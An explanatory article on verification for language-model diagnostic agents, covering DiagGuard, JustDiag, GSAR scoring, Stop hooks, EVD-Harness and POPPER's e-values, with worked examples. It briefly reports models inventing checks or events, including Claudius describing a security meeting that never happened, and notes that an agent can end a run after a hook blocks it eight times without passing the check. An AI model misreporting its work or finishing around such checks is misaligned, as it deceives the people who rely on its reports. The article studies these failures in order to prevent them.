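DiagGuard raised accuracy in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 points. The smallest and largest gains both come from a set of only 57 incidents, where 3.5 points is two incidents. The largest gain was for an agent that had originally solved only two. A more precise test, with 400 incidents and five runs per set-up, used ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro.

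| Set-up | Correct diagnoses | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 43.5% | $0.09 |
| With the data profile | 48.0% | $0.10 |
| With the checks | 47.6% | $0.17 |
| With both | 52.5% | $0.16 |

Extra computation alone can't explain these results, since the set-up that used the most computation gained the least. On the 57 incidents, DiagGuard also reduced the share of runs in which agents left a claimed connection untested from 57% to 45%. But agents did not misunderstand what a measurement meant significantly less often, so making an agent collect evidence does not ensure that it interprets the evidence correctly.

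### Allowing a case to stay open

SIA and DiagGuard both end with a diagnosis, but *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also leave a case open. It breaks each hypothesis into claims, and specialist agents judge whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. A case can end as "resolved" or "provisionally resolved". Otherwise, the system marks it "need more evidence" if useful checks remain and "stalled" if none do.

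Bi and colleagues ran the system on 66 real incidents from a large data centre, using Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 compared the results with engineers' accounts. The average diagnosis score was 51.0 without these additions and 57.7 with them, while the number of completed cases fell from 65 to 62.

In one incident, a surge of connections coincided with heavy load and slow storage. The simpler system marked the case as resolved and attributed the incident to the disks. JustDiag's leading explanation was an application overwhelmed by connections, but it marked the case as stalled because it could not rule out the other causes, and it recommended a next check.

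Bi and colleagues call the cases that JustDiag left open "calibrated non-closure". Calibration requires its best guesses to be wrong more often in those cases than in the ones it closed, and four open cases are too few to show this. JustDiag also scored higher for process quality (50.5 against 44.0), but it was designed to produce the kind of record that scores well on that measure.

### Labelling each claim

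A report can mix facts that a tool has confirmed with guesses that sound just as certain. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, has a model label every claim in a report as grounded in the evidence, ungrounded, contradicted or complementary. A complementary claim offers another explanation that doesn't conflict with the rest. Each claim also has a weight, which is higher for a tool result than for an inference. If G, U, X and K are the total weights of the four kinds of claim, in that order, then

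score = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

In the paper, ρ is 0.5. A score of at least 0.80 lets the report through, a score from 0.65 to 0.80 sends it back for rewriting, and a lower score starts a new investigation.

This formula has a serious flaw because it penalises a contradicted claim less than an unsupported one. Suppose a report has three grounded claims and one ungrounded one, all with a weight of 1. Its score is 3/4 = 0.75, so the system rewrites it. If the evidence instead contradicts the fourth claim, the score is 3/3.5 = 0.86, and the system accepts the report unchanged.

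The complementary label causes another problem. Kamelhar tested the system on FEVER, a set of factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia. Claude Opus 4.7 gave this label to 44% of the claims that FEVER marks as lacking enough information. Half of the 200 claims passed, but only 18 did when the system treated complementary claims as ungrounded. Kamelhar counts the difference as a benefit, but a claim isn't supported just because it doesn't conflict with the evidence, since several incompatible hypotheses can each fit the same evidence.

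GSAR also labelled only 6% to 31% of false claims as contradicted, while two simpler methods caught 63% and 100%. The method that caught 100% had been trained on FEVER, and GSAR may have labelled some false claims as ungrounded instead. Removing parts of GSAR changed its decisions in consistent directions across four judge models, but this doesn't show that the decisions were right.

### Blocking an early conclusion

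A stronger method is a verification requirement, a rule that blocks a conclusion until the model or another program has carried out a named check. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code, its coding agent, explains how to set one with a "Stop hook", a script that runs when Claude tries to finish. The script can keep Claude working until, for example, the software's tests pass. Anthropic calls written instructions "advisory" and hooks "deterministic", but Claude Code lets the agent stop after a hook has blocked it eight times in a row, so a run can still finish without passing the check.

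A hook works well when a script can detect success. A rule for a diagnosis is harder to write, because someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, using 1,050 published medical cases. After each observation, a model either waited for the next one or chose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Three other models had marked the point where the evidence first ruled out all nine wrong options, and the researchers kept only cases where the three agreed.

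All nine models tested often answered too early or too late. When the researchers switched on thinking mode in seven of them, at least 94% of diagnoses came too early. For Qwen3-235B, the share of early diagnoses rose from 50% to almost 100%, and its accuracy fell from 55% to 17%.

Feng and colleagues then tried a rule they call the Natural Gate. Whenever a model tried to answer before the marked point, the gate replaced its answer with "wait". From that point on, the gate no longer intervened. On the cases that a model had originally answered too early, accuracy rose by 30 to 48 points, depending on the model.

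The gate can't be used on real patients because it relies on knowing the right diagnosis and the whole record in advance. It measures how much answering too early harms diagnosis, and the harm was large. The models could often identify the disease when made to wait.

Feng and colleagues built EVD-Harness to get a usable rule. When a model proposes a diagnosis, a second call to the same model looks for missing information that could change the choice, and quotes the evidence that favours the diagnosis over the alternatives. A program then confirms that the quotations appear in the patient's record. If either check fails, the system holds off on the diagnosis. EVD-Harness also gives the model reference pages, drawn from other case reports, on how to tell similar diseases apart.

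| Model | Correct | Answered too early | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61% → 76% | 50% → 15% | 3% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% → 68% | 22% → 18% | 39% → 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% → 63% | 36% → 14% | 16% → 6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60% → 78% | 50% → 20% | 5% → 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34% → 85% | 11% → 11% | 60% → 8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 improved the most. On its own it had left most cases undiagnosed, so its improvement did not come from rushing less, and a rule that only blocked early answers would not have fixed the problem. The reference pages contributed more than the second look. On 200 of the cases, removing the pages lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 points, and removing the second look lowered it by 3.5 to 9.

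### Limiting false conclusions with e-values

A rule such as "stop when the evidence looks strong" is risky if a model can keep running tests. Suppose a hypothesis is false and each independent test has a 5% chance of supporting it by luck. After 14 tests, the chance of at least one lucky result is 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%.

POPPER, which Kexin Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to prevent this. Suppose the hypothesis is that a gene controls an immune signal. One agent derives a measurable consequence, such as a difference in the signal between cells with and without a working copy of the gene. Another tests for that difference in existing data. The system converts the result into an e-value, multiplies it by those from earlier tests, and either accepts the hypothesis or derives another consequence to test.

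An e-value is a number, zero or higher, that measures evidence against a null hypothesis, here that the gene does not control the signal. If the null hypothesis is true, the e-value must be at most 1 on average. It works like a bet at fair odds. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes all their money on each test, and the e-value is what each dollar becomes, so the gambler's total is the product of the e-values. If the null hypothesis is true, no strategy makes money on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. A system that accepts a hypothesis only when the product reaches 20 will therefore accept a false one at most 5% of the time, however many tests it runs.

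Suppose three tests give e-values of 4, 0.8 and 7. The running product is 4, then 3.2, then

4 × 0.8 × 7 = 22.4

This passes the threshold of 20. The second result counted slightly against the hypothesis, and the system can't leave it out. Many statistical tests instead give a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true. One standard conversion is e = 1/(2√p), which turns p-values of 0.016, 0.39 and 0.005 into roughly these three e-values.

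Huang and colleagues tested POPPER in six fields, including biology, economics and sociology, and report that it kept false positives under control while still confirming many true hypotheses. On complex biological hypotheses, it performed about as well as human scientists and took a tenth of the time.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that a language model can break. One is that if the main hypothesis is false, the implication being tested is false too. An agent breaks this assumption if it tests only whether the gene's activity and the signal rise together. A third factor could raise both, so the test could come out positive even if the gene doesn't control the signal. POPPER has a model judge whether each test is relevant, but that model can be wrong.

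Each e-value must also be valid given the results so far. In the server example, let the null hypothesis be that the backup job is not to blame. A log showing the backups running has probability 0.98 if the job is to blame and 0.60 if not, and the ratio of these, 1.63, is a valid e-value. Multiplying the e-values from seven such nights would give 1.63⁷ ≈ 31, which passes the threshold. But if the backup runs on a fixed schedule, the other six logs can be predicted from the first, so their e-values should be close to 1 and the product should be about 1.6.

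Even with a 5% error rate, more than 5% of the accepted hypotheses can be false. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and accepts 60 of the true ones. It may also accept up to 5% of the 900 false ones, or 45, in which case only 60 of the 105 accepted hypotheses (57%) would be true.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Checks take time and money. JustDiag needed 457 seconds per incident instead of 316, and about 40% more tokens. DiagGuard's two additions cost seven cents per incident and solved nine more incidents per hundred. That comes to about 78 cents per extra correct diagnosis, which is cheap compared with an engineer's time. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) recommends testing chains of automatic checks before using them widely, because they can increase token use.

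SIA leaves part of the work to the user, who has to answer its questions. Ten people with technical training rated its time efficiency 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for a model that answered at once, but they still preferred SIA overall (4.5 to 3.0).

Waiting to conclude uses more tokens, and it can also do serious harm. The medical cases used by Feng and colleagues have no penalty for delay, but a real patient may get worse before the decisive test comes back. A doctor sometimes has to start treatment on a probable diagnosis and keep investigating.

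A rough calculation can help decide whether a check is worth making. Reading the backup log raised the chance of guessing the server's fault correctly from 50% to 61%. If a wrong guess wastes an hour, those 11 percentage points save 0.11 × 60 = 6.6 minutes on average, so the log is worth reading if that takes less than 6.6 minutes. If every possible result would lead to the same action, the check has no value for that decision.

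### Checks that show nothing

A model may report a check that it never ran. Claudius, for example, reported a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. Anthropic therefore advises developers to have Claude show the command it ran and the output, instead of just reporting success. Having a program compare the report with the record of tool calls is safer still, much as EVD-Harness compares quotations with the patient's record. That comparison can catch an invented quotation but not an irrelevant one, such as "The patient has a fever" when a fever fits most of the candidate diagnoses.

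A model may also run a real check that would have passed even if its hypothesis were false. The agent that confirmed a failed database connection did this, since a crashed database would have produced the same failure. An honestly calculated e-value exposes this problem. If a result is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false, its e-value is 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the accumulated evidence unchanged.

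A check that nearly always reports a problem is also uninformative. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. If a reviewer reports gaps in 95% of flawed work and 90% of sound work, its report is almost no evidence of a flaw. Anthropic suggests limiting the reviewer to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. A developer can also test the check on work with and without known faults to see whether its results differ.

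### When no check can be run

When the model has no tools and the user can't answer its questions, it can still write a report that makes the next check easy for someone else. When JustDiag leaves a case open, it records its best hypothesis, the alternatives that remain, the evidence that conflicts with them, the missing evidence that would separate them, and the next checks to run. Adding probabilities is also useful, including one for causes the model hasn't thought of.

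Before anyone has opened the slow server's log, the model could report a 10% probability for unlisted causes and reduce the original probabilities to match.

| Candidate | Probability | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup job | 45% | Whether the backups were running during the slowdown |
| Memory leak | 27% | Whether memory use climbs until the weekly restart |
| Heavy traffic | 18% | Whether requests rise at the same time each night |
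| Something else | 10% | Whether the server is still slow with all three ruled out |

The report should also state that the model has checked none of these and that the probabilities come from its general knowledge of slow servers.

Sometimes the most useful check tests a less likely cause. Suppose, ignoring the unlisted causes, that a chart would show memory use climbing with probability 0.9 if there is a leak and 0.1 otherwise. The best guess is then the leak if memory is climbing and the backup job if it isn't. That guess will be right 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, compared with 61% after reading the backup log. If the user has time for only one check, the model should ask for the memory chart, even though it assigns the backup job the highest probability.
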